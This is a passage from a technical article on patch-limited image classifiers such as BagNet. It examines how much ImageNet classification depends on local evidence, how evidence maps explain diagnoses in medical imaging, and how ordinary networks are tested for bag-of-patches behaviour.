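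For every patch in a new picture, the program measures the distance to each dictionary patch and to its contrast-reversed copy. It marks the nearest ones with a 1 and the rest with a 0, and the number of 1s is set to 40% of the dictionary size. It then averages these values over overlapping regions, and a linear classifier, the only part that learns from labels, turns the averages into class scores. This gave 33.2% top-1 and 54.3% top-5 accuracy. Doubling the resolution of both pictures and patches raised top-1 accuracy to 35.9%. Keeping the original resolution and adding a hidden layer to the classifier instead raised top-1 accuracy to 39.4% and top-5 to 62.1%.

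Thiry and colleagues call the last result competitive with a BagNet of similar patch size, meaning BagNet-9, which scored 70.0%. This comparison favors the dictionary, because six pixels out of 64 cover the same share of a picture's width as 21 pixels out of 224, which is closer to BagNet-17 (80.5%). Their classifier also has some access to layout. Judging by its stated dimensions, the linear version has separate weights for different positions in a window about 51 pixels wide, so a blue patch can count for more near the top than near the bottom. Older Fisher-vector systems, built on hand-designed descriptors, had already scored higher than the dictionary. The dictionary result still shows that unlearned patches contain a good deal of class information, but learned patch features account for most of BagNet's accuracy.

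Carter and colleagues reduced the number of pixels instead of the distance between them. Their program starts with a full picture and uses a trained network's gradients to choose the 100 pixels whose removal should least reduce the network's confidence in its answer. It masks those pixels by setting them to zero, then repeats the process until only 10% of the pixels remain. They processed all of ImageNet this way and trained new networks on the masked pictures. Inception v3, an ordinary deep network, reached 71.4% top-1 accuracy on the masked test pictures, compared with 77.2% on full ones.

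Because the program chose the pixels to preserve the first network's prediction, their positions may carry information about that prediction even if their colours carry little. A control experiment avoided this problem by choosing 10% of the pixels at random, and Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy on them. Top-5 accuracy was slightly higher with the random pixels (85.4%) than with the selected ones (83.7%). This is consistent with the selected positions carrying information about the prediction, since pixels chosen to support one answer would help with the first guess more than with the next four.

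Even the result with random pixels shows how much redundancy an ImageNet picture contains. It is weak evidence about global structure, because pixels scattered over the whole picture still show the outlines of large objects. A network trained on them can use the arrangement of distant parts, which BagNet cannot. Of the three approaches, only BagNet strictly limits the distance over which it can combine pixels. Thiry and colleagues limited the learning, and Carter and colleagues limited the amount of information.

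### Why local evidence is enough on ImageNet

Part of the explanation is statistical and would apply to any set of detailed photographs. Many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose, for illustration, that a patch's evidence for the correct class exceeds its evidence for one particular wrong class by 0.4 standard deviations on average, and that the difference is normally distributed. A single patch then favours the correct class about 66% of the time, while the average of 36 independent patches favours it 99% of the time. A picture has room for 36 patches, each 33 pixels wide, without overlap. The real benefit is smaller because patches from the same picture are not independent (neighbouring patches often show the same fur) and because the correct class has 999 rivals.

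The network adds up clues from separate patches, so each patch has to contain some, and results on small pictures suggest that resolution affects this. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, *PatchGuard* reports 85.4% accuracy for BagNet-17 and 97.0% for a ResNet. On ImageNette, which also has ten classes, the figures are 95.9% and 99.6%. *PatchGuard* attributes the weakness of BagNet-based defences on CIFAR-10 to the dataset's low resolution. Thiry and colleagues' gain from doubling the resolution also suggests that resolution matters, since their larger patches covered the same share of the picture as before and only showed it in more detail.

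Another common explanation is that many ImageNet classes are fine-grained. Roughly 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds. Many breeds have similar outlines, so the coat and face, which offer plenty of local detail, may distinguish them better than overall shape does. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Patch-limited models also do very well on ImageNette, which has no closely related classes. Even BagNet-9 reaches 92.5% there, so local evidence is evidently enough for coarse distinctions too, at least among ten classes.

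Carter and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They measured how many pixels Inception v3 needed to stay at least 90% confident in its answer. The average was 9% of the picture, but this varied widely by class. Three of the five classes that needed the most pixels were dog breeds, led by the English foxhound at 40%, and a fourth was a bird. The five that needed the fewest were all manufactured objects, such as wallets and bath towels, at under 2%. Breeds may require more pixels because each looks like many others. But a pixel count doesn't show how far apart the useful pixels are, so this is not a direct test of locality. A direct test would compare BagNet with ResNet-50 separately on animals and on objects.

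Typical backgrounds are a third candidate. Carter and colleagues found that the pixels sufficient for "giant panda" included bamboo, those for "pizza" lay largely on the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" lay in the sky. Across 1,000 pictures, the sufficient pixels were concentrated near the borders, although the objects are usually near the centre. But a picture can contain several sufficient sets of pixels, and the search returns only one. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based search also produced maps with more edge pixels than the slower original search did. The border pixels show that backgrounds can support an answer, but not that the network normally relies on them.

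Brendel and Bethge saw little sign that BagNet relied on backgrounds. In ten randomly chosen pictures, most of the evidence came from the objects, and the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. Ten pictures is a small sample, though, and the fingers in the tench photographs show that things other than the object can matter a lot for some classes. Neither study trained a patch-limited model on backgrounds alone, which would measure their contribution more directly.

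Brendel and Bethge stress that classifying ImageNet images never requires more than local features. The photographs show real objects, whose parts nearly always appear in their usual arrangement, so a picture with wheels, spokes and a saddle is almost certainly a picture of a bicycle. Checking the arrangement would rarely change the answer, and a network that treats five loose wheels as a bicycle loses no accuracy, because the test contains no such picture. BagNet's accuracy is the main evidence for this argument. However, under the newer recipe, BagNet-33 still scores 7 points below ResNet-50, and the arrangement may well determine the answer for some of the pictures behind that gap.

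### Closed contours as a test case

The same method can check whether any other task needs global structure. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2020) applied it to deciding whether a line closes on itself, which seems to require global structure by definition. Psychologists believe that people solve this task by following the contour over long distances.

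Each picture was 256 pixels wide and contained one main contour of three to nine straight segments, either closed or with a gap of 20 to 50 pixels. It also had 10 to 25 distracting lines, called flankers, each made of one or two segments at least 32 pixels long. Human volunteers saw two pictures for a tenth of a second each and picked the one with the closed contour 88% of the time. Funke and colleagues had expected the task to be hard for deep networks, but a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on 14,000 such pictures, classified single pictures with 99.95% accuracy. These figures alone do not establish that the network had learned to follow contours.

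They then trained BagNet-33 on the task, and it reached almost 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its evidence maps showed that it identified open contours from patches containing a loose end on a short segment. This worked because the flankers, which also have loose ends, only had segments about as long as a patch is wide, or longer, whereas the main contour could contain shorter ones. The experimenters had introduced this cue by accident when they chose the segment lengths.

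BagNet's high accuracy showed that a network could get close to 90% on these pictures without following the contour. It didn't show how ResNet-50 had solved the task, so Funke and colleagues tested both networks, without further training, on pictures in which flankers also had short segments. BagNet failed, as expected if it relied on short loose ends. ResNet-50 continued to do well, so it probably didn't depend on that cue. But its accuracy dropped to about chance when the lines changed in colour or thickness, so it had not acquired a general concept of closedness either, or at least didn't apply it consistently.

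BagNet's failure on the altered pictures doesn't prove that they require global structure. The network had learned one local cue, which the change made useless, and it might have found another if Funke and colleagues had retrained it on the altered pictures. A low score can also result from poor training, as the 12-point gains on ImageNet from a newer training recipe show. To show that a task needs global structure, its designer has to make sure that small patches carry no information about the answer, for instance by building both classes from the same local pieces. A patch-limited model can then help find mistakes in the design, because any score clearly above chance means that a local cue remains.

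## Reading which patches decided the answer

Funke and colleagues found the loose line ends by looking at BagNet's evidence maps, the grids of patch scores that the network averages into its logits. The same maps can show which parts of a photograph or medical scan led to a diagnosis or an error.

### Producing a map and ranking patches

An evidence map requires applying a class's weights at each position before averaging. The published BagNet averages first, so users had to run it on many separate patches to get a map. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) swapped the two steps in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, which leaves the logits unchanged and produces the maps for all classes in one pass.

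The value in row *i* and column *j* belongs to the 33-pixel-wide square that starts 8*i* pixels from the top of the picture and 8*j* pixels from the left, if rows and columns count from 0 and the network adds no padding. Software usually enlarges the map to the size of the picture and overlays it in colour. In the ten maps that Brendel and Bethge published for random test pictures, most of the evidence lay along the outlines of objects or on distinctive details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin or the eyes and legs of animals.

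Each map describes only one picture, so to find the strongest cues for a class, Brendel and Bethge ran BagNet on all of ImageNet's validation pictures and ranked the patches by their evidence for that class. They then looked at the top seven patches from pictures with that label and the top seven from pictures with other labels. Patches in the second group could cause BagNet to misclassify a picture.

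The top patches for "tench" showed the fingers against green mentioned earlier. Those for "book jacket" showed lettering, and the strongest patches from images of other classes showed text on T-shirts and websites. Flamingo patches showed beaks, which are easy to confuse with those of storks. For "groom", the main cue was the place where a suit meets the neck, which also appears in many other classes. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for "handheld computer".

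Even a good model is likely to give high scores to some patches from the wrong classes, because those classes supply far more candidates. The validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the seven patches from the right class come from 50 pictures and the seven from the wrong classes come from 49,950. Each patch also has only 1/576 of the weight in the logit, so a ranking of the strongest patches doesn't show how the network arrives at a typical answer.

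### Comparing two maps after an error

When BagNet misclassifies a picture, the map of the predicted class shows the evidence for the wrong answer, and the map of the true class shows the evidence for the correct one. Brendel and Bethge compared these maps for pictures that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 misclassified. BagNet classified a picture of a cleaver as "granny smith", a green apple. The three strongest patches showed the edges of cucumber pieces, which look like the edge of an apple. It classified a picture labelled "miniskirt", which contained prominent letters, as "book jacket". In a picture of a thimble, some patches resembled a gas mask when seen on their own, and in another picture a green blanket had a texture like guacamole. These explanations apply only to BagNet's errors, and VGG-16 may have failed on the same pictures for other reasons.

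Subtracting one map from the other is more exact than comparing them by eye. Write *e*ₚ(a) for the evidence of patch *p* for class a. It follows from the softmax formula that

log( probability of a / probability of b ) = (1/*P*) Σₚ ( *e*ₚ(a) − *e*ₚ(b) ).

Suppose a cucumber patch has evidence values of 30 for "granny smith" and 5 for "cleaver", while a patch on the blade has 20 and 24 (these numbers are invented). Both patches look strong in the "granny smith" map, but only the cucumber patch favours "granny smith" over "cleaver".

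### What the map leaves unexplained

Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" narrowly, to mean how a model combines the evidence from small patches into an answer. BagNet's maps are exact in this sense, but they don't explain why the network gives a particular patch its score, because the patch's 1,089 pixels still pass through dozens of non-linear layers. "Fingers against green" is a human description of the top tench patches. The network might be responding to skin colour, to parallel edges or to the contrast between skin and green. An experimenter could vary these separately and measure how the score changes. This is easier than in an ordinary network because nothing outside the patch can affect its score.

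Even the narrow sense requires a small receptive field. In *Soft-CAM*, Berens (2025) read evidence maps from ResNet-50 and VGG-16 in the same way, and ResNet-50's accuracy on retinal photographs stayed at 89.9%. But both networks have wide receptive fields, so a high value over a lesion doesn't prove that the lesion produced it.

An exact map also may not highlight what an expert would. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, point out that a map can outline a disease correctly and still be a poor explanation if the network relied on something else. Conversely, if a patch-limited model relies on a printed letter in the corner of an X-ray, a map that highlights the letter explains the model well, even though the model is bad. Medical studies often measure how many highlighted patches contain a lesion. Because a BagNet's map shows exactly where its evidence came from, this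 number measures whether the model uses lesions.

### Small lesions in the retina

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, begins with tiny bulges in blood vessels and small bleeds, which suits a network with small patches. In 2023, Djoumessi and colleagues used a data set of 45,923 retinal photographs to train and test a BagNet-33 that detects at least moderate disease. Its maps were cluttered with positive and negative values, and many of the positive ones lay in healthy areas. On 15 test pictures that an ophthalmologist had annotated, only 22% of the positive patches contained a lesion. They therefore added a penalty to the training error:

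total error = classification error + λ Σ |*e*|.

The sum covers every value in every map, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training now pushes values towards zero unless they help enough with the classification. The share of positive patches with a lesion rose to 79%, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.8%. ResNet-50 reached 94.2%. When the ophthalmologist looked again at the few positive patches without a marked lesion, she judged that almost all probably contained one she had missed.

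The penalty did more damage in a version that graded the disease in five steps. The sparse BagNet recognised none of the severe cases and graded 95% of them as moderate. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, because just 3% of the pictures were severe. Djoumessi and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger lesions of advanced disease. But the BagNet without the penalty recognised 52% of the severe cases with patches of the same size, so patch size alone can't explain the failure.

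In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether such maps help doctors. They trained a sparse BagNet to detect even mild disease, and it reached 90.6% accuracy, against 91.4% for ResNet-50. It was more accurate than ResNet-50 on five of ten outside data sets and less accurate on the other five. The program drew up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence. On 65 pictures annotated by three ophthalmologists, about 95% of the boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66% of the boxes produced by applying guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, to ResNet-50. The researchers did not measure how many lesions the boxes missed.

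Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, then judged sets of 60 photographs under three conditions. The experimenters chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on a quarter of them.

| Help given | Accuracy, all pictures | Accuracy, mild disease | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Model's answer and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
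| Answer, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the model's answer. The boxes seemed to help further with mild disease, but the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The time saved was statistically significant. *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane* (2025) describes a similar model for another eye disease. That model also performed about as well as an ordinary network, and its explanations agreed well with ophthalmologists' expertise.

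### Comparing patches with learned examples

Proto-BagNets partly explain why a patch scores highly. In *This actually looks like that* (2024), Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues trained one to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. The network learns five *prototypes* per class, each tied to a real patch from a training picture. For a new picture, it compares the features at every position with each prototype and averages the five highest similarities. A user can see which training patch a new patch resembles. Because only the five highest similarities count, a patch's contribution depends on the other patches, as with maximum pooling.

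An ophthalmologist who was shown the five disease prototypes without context could describe each one, for instance as "typical drusen". In 40 annotated scans, 84% of the regions that best matched these prototypes contained drusen. Hiding everything except the matching regions hardly changed the network's ability to separate diseased from healthy scans. The network was less accurate than BagNet and ResNet-50. On 498 test scans it scored 96.8% (about 16 errors), against 98.8% for BagNet (about 6) and 99.4% for ResNet-50 (about 3).

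Brendel and Bethge had criticised earlier prototype networks because two patches can have similar features without sharing anything a person would recognise. The match with drusen is some evidence that this isn't the case here, but it doesn't show which property of the patches made their features similar.

### Tissue, X-rays and muscle scans

In microscope pictures of tissue, a few cells can determine the diagnosis. *Deep Learning Under the Microscope* (Paschali, Naeem and colleagues, 2019) trained BagNet-9 on single crops of large pictures and on groups of crops. With groups of crops from a set of 100 colorectal pictures, BagNet-9 reached 98% accuracy, against 93% for a ResNet-50 trained the same way. The difference is only about five pictures, but BagNet-9 was also ahead on a much larger set of lymph-node slides, by 86.9% to 84.9%. Two pathologists praised the detail of the network's maps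 and found its decisions easy to interpret. The study did not test whether the maps made them faster or more accurate.

Wienholt and colleagues applied the idea to chest X-rays with larger patches. They cut each picture into 64 separate squares, each 64 pixels wide, ran the same network on every square and averaged the logits. This separated diseased from healthy pictures about as well as running the same network on whole pictures (0.907 against 0.908, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The highest point of the map lay inside the radiologists' outline of the finding in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM, a common method for ordinary networks. More than half of the peaks were still outside the outline, either because the squares are coarse or because the strongest evidence was elsewhere.

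The muscle study by Abbaspour Onari and colleagues was less encouraging. They combined BagNet-33 with a ResNet-50 that supplied information from the whole image, and tested the combination on 1,371 scans for distal myopathy, a group of muscle diseases. BagNet-33 alone reached 85.0% accuracy, ResNet-50 93.6% and the combination 94.8%. Accuracy varied too much between test rounds to tell whether the combination was better than ResNet-50 alone.

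Seven radiologists judged the combined network's maps for five scans. They complained of highlights outside the relevant muscles and of areas that were "very broad and generic". None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. The radiologists' responses reflect poorly on the combined network's maps but don't test BagNet's, because the maps they saw displayed features weighted with information from ResNet-50, not the class evidence of separate patches.

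### Where small patches suit the diagnosis

The next table compares patch-limited models with ResNet-50 on six tasks. The macular degeneration and five-grade retinopathy results come from *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection*, which tested both networks alone as well as in hybrids.

| Task | Patch width | Patch-limited model | ResNet-50 |
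|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in colorectal tissue | 9 | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 33 | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Drusen in retinal scans | 33 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Macular degeneration, six grades | 33 | 74.5% | 78.2% |
| Distal myopathy in muscle scans | 33 | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Breast ultrasound | 33 | 66.0% | 81.8% |

Limiting a network to small patches reduces performance little or not at all when a few cells or a tiny lesion are enough for the diagnosis. ResNet-50 does better on macular degeneration, which often has larger lesions. In muscle scans, location probably matters too. On one of the two scan types, diseased muscle is bright, but so are blood vessels and joint fluid, and a small bright patch may not show which of these it contains. Resolution also matters, because 33 pixels cover 15% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 6% of a 512-pixel one. Djoumessi and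 colleagues suggest adjusting the patch size to the task and the resolution.

### Ways to misread a map

Because BagNet-33's patches overlap, one small spot can lie in as many as 25 of them and raise a 5 by 5 block of values, so counting high values doesn't give the number of lesions. Smoothing can also mislead. Wienholt and colleagues shift the image by a few pixels at a time and average the resulting maps, which removes the blocky look, but every score still comes from a square 64 pixels wide.

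A patch can provide high evidence for many classes at once. If a beak adds as much to "stork" as to "flamingo", it helps rule out "typewriter" but does not help separate the two birds. This is visible only in the difference between the two birds' maps. The softmax depends only on differences between classes, so adding 10 to a patch's evidence for every class would change all the maps but none of the probabilities. Zero therefore has no fixed meaning in a model that uses the softmax. Wienholt and colleagues' model gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each finding, so they can treat positive values as evidence for the finding, negative values as evidence against it and values near zero as neither.

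Negative evidence is easy to overlook when a display shows only the strongest positive patches. Suppose 10 patches each have an evidence value of +50 for a disease and the other 566 each have −1. The total is 500 − 566 = −66, so the disease gets a negative logit despite the ten strongly positive patches on the map. In the 2023 retinal study, most of the non-zero values in diseased eyes were negative, even with the sparsity penalty. The total can also be too high. In the 2025 study, two clinicians reviewed 30 photographs that the model had wrongly classified as diseased with high confidence. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

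The colour scale can also hide evidence. Some boxes in the 2025 study surrounded areas that looked blank on the map because the values there were positive but too small to show in the chosen colours. Readers can compare two maps by eye only if both use the same scale.

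## Testing whether an ordinary network behaves like a bag of patches

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and two deeper networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, to test whether ordinary networks classify images in a similar way. They used five comparisons because, as they point out, there is no sensible measure of the distance between two networks.

### Correlated logits

The simplest test compares only the outputs of two networks, by calculating the correlation between their logits on the same images. A correlation of 1 means that the logits rise and fall exactly in line. The correlation with VGG-16 was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33.

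These numbers are hard to judge without a baseline, such as the correlation between two copies of VGG-16 trained from different starting weights. Any two accurate classifiers give high logits to the correct class and closely related classes and low logits to unrelated ones, so their logits will correlate even if they use different methods. Across the three BagNets, the correlation rises with accuracy, which is as consistent with this explanation as with a shared method. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation a first hint, because it does not show how the networks produce their logits.

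### Scrambling a picture by texture synthesis

Shuffling tiles is a flawed way to scramble a picture because the seams change the local features. Brendel and Bethge therefore used an algorithm from *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) that generates a new picture with the same feature statistics as an existing one.

The algorithm passes the original picture through VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and records the value of every feature at every position in several layers. For each layer it then computes a *Gram matrix*, which has one entry for each pair of features:

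*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ.

Here *F*ᵢₖ is the value of feature *i* at position *k*. Suppose a layer has four positions, one feature responds to red with the values 1, 0, 1, 0, and another responds to vertical edges with the values 1, 0, 0, 1. Their entry in the matrix is 1, because only the first position has both red and a vertical edge. Reordering the positions in the same way for both features doesn't change the sum, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur.

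Next, the algorithm starts from random noise and uses gradients to adjust the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of the original. If it matches only the first layer, the result is little more than noise with the right colours and frequencies. If it matches all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the results for many natural textures are almost indistinguishable from the originals. A photograph of an object keeps its local pieces but loses their overall arrangement. These pieces get larger as the algorithm matches more layers.

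VGG-16 classified 90.1% of ordinary pictures correctly and 79.4% of the scrambled ones. These are probably top-5 accuracies, judging by the first number. Errors roughly doubled, but the network still recognised most of the objects. Brendel and Bethge write that people find the scrambled pictures much harder, but give no human accuracy. They conclude that VGG-16 relies on statistics of local features rather than global shape.

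"Local" is used loosely here. By the receptive field rule from earlier, a unit in the fourth pooling layer of VGG-19 covers 124 pixels, more than half the width of a 224-pixel picture. Matching that layer can therefore preserve arrangements too large to fit in a 33-pixel patch. Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer and got 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the full network. This shows that the final step can work without position information, but the units in that layer have receptive fields wider than the picture, so they can already contain information about its layout.

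The test is also somewhat circular. The algorithm adjusts the pixels until a VGG network's features have the right statistics, and then a closely related network classifies the result, which gives it an advantage that people don't have. The scrambling is also incomplete at the borders. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box in the lower left of one source picture reappeared in the lower left of the synthesised textures. They traced this to features that respond only along the edges of the picture, probably because of zero padding.

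The method's main limitation is that it works poorly on ResNets and DenseNets, so Brendel and Bethge could report a result only for VGG-16. They suggested it might fail because distant parts of a picture interact more strongly in the deeper networks. If so, the failure would be evidence that those networks use global structure.

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, found a different cause in ResNet's skip connections. Style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another, uses the same Gram matrices. Removing the skip connections from ResNet-50 improved the results drastically, and adding them to a network resembling VGG made its results poor. Skip connections let a few features grow very large from layer to layer, and the algorithm then mostly matches those few. Smoothing the feature values before computing the matrices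 largely solved the problem.

The difference between the architectures was even clearer in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about objects or their layout. The failure is therefore not evidence for or against ResNets using global structure. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well a ResNet classifies pictures scrambled with the smoothed features, which would have extended the original test. Researchers have continued to use VGG to synthesise textures. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), for example, uses a version of VGG-19.

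### The additivity test

Scrambling tests whether a network ignores position. The *additivity test* checks whether it also adds up the contributions of separate regions, as BagNet does. Write ℓ(**x**) for the logit of a class on picture **x**, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on for changes to separate regions. In BagNet-*q*, if the regions are more than *q* pixels apart, then

ℓ(**x**) − ℓ(**x** + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ ℓ(**x**) − ℓ(**x** + δᵢ) ].

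The left side is the drop in the logit when all the changes happen together, and the right side is the sum of the drops when each happens alone. They are equal because no image patch is wide enough to touch two of the changed regions.

An invented example with two regions of a bicycle photograph shows what a failure looks like:

| Masked region | Logit, additive network | Logit, network with interactions |
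|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Front wheel | 8 | 9 |
| Frame | 9 | 9 |
| Front wheel and frame | 7 | 4 |

In the additive network, the separate drops are 2 and 1, and the joint drop is 3. In the other network, the separate drops add up to 2, but the joint drop is 6. There, either the wheel or the frame is nearly enough to support "bicycle" on its own, so the effect of hiding the wheel depends on whether the frame is visible.

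Brendel and Bethge divided each picture into a grid of squares and selected every second square in every second row, which covers about a quarter of the picture. They masked squares by replacing their pixels with the square's average colour. They then calculated the correlation between the change in the network's output when all the selected squares were masked together and the sum of the changes when each was masked separately. By this measure, VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had more.

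A high correlation is weaker evidence of additivity than equality would be. If the joint drop were always twice the sum of the separate drops, the correlation would be 1 even though the network was not additive. The size of the squares also equals the gap between them, so the test can't separate the effect of distance from that of hiding larger pieces.

Additivity and indifference to layout are separate properties. A linear classifier with a separate weight for every pixel passes the test, yet its answer depends on where things are in the image. A bag of features with maximum pooling fails the test even though it ignores layout. VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers, which can give different weights to different positions, so it may use position even though it is nearly additive.

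The test also treats all interactions alike. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes low-order interactions, which involve few regions and mostly capture parts of objects, from high-order ones, which involve many regions and can capture a whole arrangement. It measures reliance on global structure by how much more accurate a network is when only the surroundings are missing and the centre is intact than when random pixels are missing. But random masking also removes pixels from every local patch, so a bag of patches could show some of this difference too.

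### Errors in the same classes

For the fourth comparison, Brendel and Bethge calculated top-5 accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes and plotted BagNet-33's results against those of ordinary networks. As a reference, they plotted VGG-11 against VGG-16, two networks of the same family. They found the distribution of errors fairly consistent between models, so classes that were hard for BagNet-33 tended to be hard for the others.

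Some classes are hard for everyone, however, because their pictures are ambiguous or their labels overlap. Two classifiers can also have the same accuracy on a class but get different pictures wrong. Comparing results picture by picture reveals those differences but doesn't account for shared difficulty. Meding (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that every model in a varied collection classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. Clear differences between models appeared only after these two groups were removed. People could predict which group a picture belonged to with 81.4% accuracy, so difficulty seems to depend largely on the pictures themselves.

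Accurate models also agree often by chance. If BagNet-33 (87.6% top-5) and VGG-16 (90.1%) made their errors independently, both would be right or both wrong on about 80% of pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a statistic called *error consistency*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures.

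Even κ does not remove the effect of shared difficulty. Suppose two models match Meding's percentages and are each right half the time, independently, on the remaining 42.5% of pictures. Both have 67% accuracy, and they agree on 79% of pictures. Chance alone would give 56% agreement, so κ is 0.52. This substantial κ comes entirely from pictures that all models get right or all get wrong. A stronger test of a shared method would use only the contested pictures and check whether the models also choose the same wrong class.

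### Masking the squares that matter to BagNet

The last of the five comparisons tests whether the regions that matter to BagNet also matter to other networks. Brendel and Bethge divided each picture into 8-by-8-pixel squares and ranked them by BagNet's evidence map. They then masked the highest-ranked squares and measured how much another network's probability for its leading class fell. A larger drop means that the masked squares mattered more to that network.

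For comparison, they also ranked the squares with four standard attribution methods. These methods have an advantage because they can use the internals of the network being tested, while BagNet's map comes from a different network. The table gives the average probability after masking 100 squares, or 13% of the picture. DeepLIFT was the best of the four methods for every network.

| Network under test | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 map | BagNet-17 map | BagNet-33 map |
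|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

BagNet-17's map did best throughout. For ResNet-50, it lowered the probability to 0.263, much further than DeepLIFT did. Its advantage was smallest for VGG-16, where DeepLIFT also beat BagNet-33's map. This complicates reading the test as a simple measure of how closely a network resembles a BagNet, because VGG-16 resembles one most in the other comparisons.

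Part of BagNet's advantage may come from the shape of its maps. Its patches overlap, so high values cluster, and masking those areas removes whole eyes or wheels. Attribution methods that work on single pixels tend to produce more scattered maps, so masking leaves pieces of each part visible. The test is also weak evidence of how a network combines the regions, because a network that checked the arrangement of wheels, frame and saddle would also lose confidence when the wheels disappeared.

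Masking can lower a network's accuracy for reasons other than the information it removes. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blackened a random half of the squares in each picture. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level, while DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, reached 70%. The remaining squares evidently contained enough information, and ResNet-50 failed because it could not handle pictures of that kind. The additivity test may have the same problem, although its average-coloured squares are a milder change than black ones.

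Brendel and Bethge interpret the deeper networks' greater robustness as a sign that they use larger spatial relationships. But the deeper networks could also have learned more local cues for each class, so that losing some matters less.

### Averages of patches in self-supervised networks

All these networks learned from labelled pictures, but Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that learn their features without labels. Training adjusts the network to produce similar *embeddings* (lists of numbers) for two random crops of the same picture. An extra term in the training error prevents the network from giving every picture the same embedding. Afterwards, a linear classifier trained on the features with labels measures how useful they are.

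Normally the crops range from small pieces to the whole picture. Chen and colleagues used patches of one fixed size and represented each picture by the average of its patch embeddings, which they call BagSSL. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, BagSSL reached 62% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 61.3% of BagNet-33 under the older recipe, although BagSSL's features were trained without labels. In a direct comparison, training on fixed-size patches reached 67.9%, while VICReg, an ordinary method of this type, reached 73.2%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the gap is due to settings they did not tune, but larger crops may also help.

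They also offer a mathematical reason why such training produces something like a bag of patches. For one version of the training error, they prove that the network tries to make the dot product of two patch embeddings proportional to

*p*(**x**₁, **x**₂) / ( *p*(**x**₁) *p*(**x**₂) ),

where the numerator is the probability that patches **x**₁ and **x**₂ occur in the same picture, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. A wheel and a saddle, for example, should have a high dot product because they often occur together. The ratio doesn't depend on where in the picture either patch lies, so this training does not reward a network for learning how the patches are arranged.

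To test an ordinary network, Chen and colleagues took a VICReg model trained on crops of all sizes and averaged its embeddings of random 100-pixel-wide patches from a picture. As they added patches, the average approached the embedding of the whole picture, and they conclude that the two are approximately equal. But each patch covers 20% of the picture, about nine times as much as a BagNet-33 patch, and can contain a good part of an object's shape. The training also explicitly makes the embeddings of crops from the same picture similar, so some convergence was expected. The result does not show that the network would behave the same way with 33-pixel patches.

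### Shuffling tiles in newer networks

The most common scrambling test is still to cut a picture into tiles and shuffle them, even though this leaves seams between the tiles. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested people and networks on shuffled pictures in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows accuracy on the shuffled pictures as a share of accuracy on the intact ones.

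| | 3 × 3 tiles (75 pixels wide) | 6 × 6 tiles (37 pixels wide) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 94% | 61% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% |

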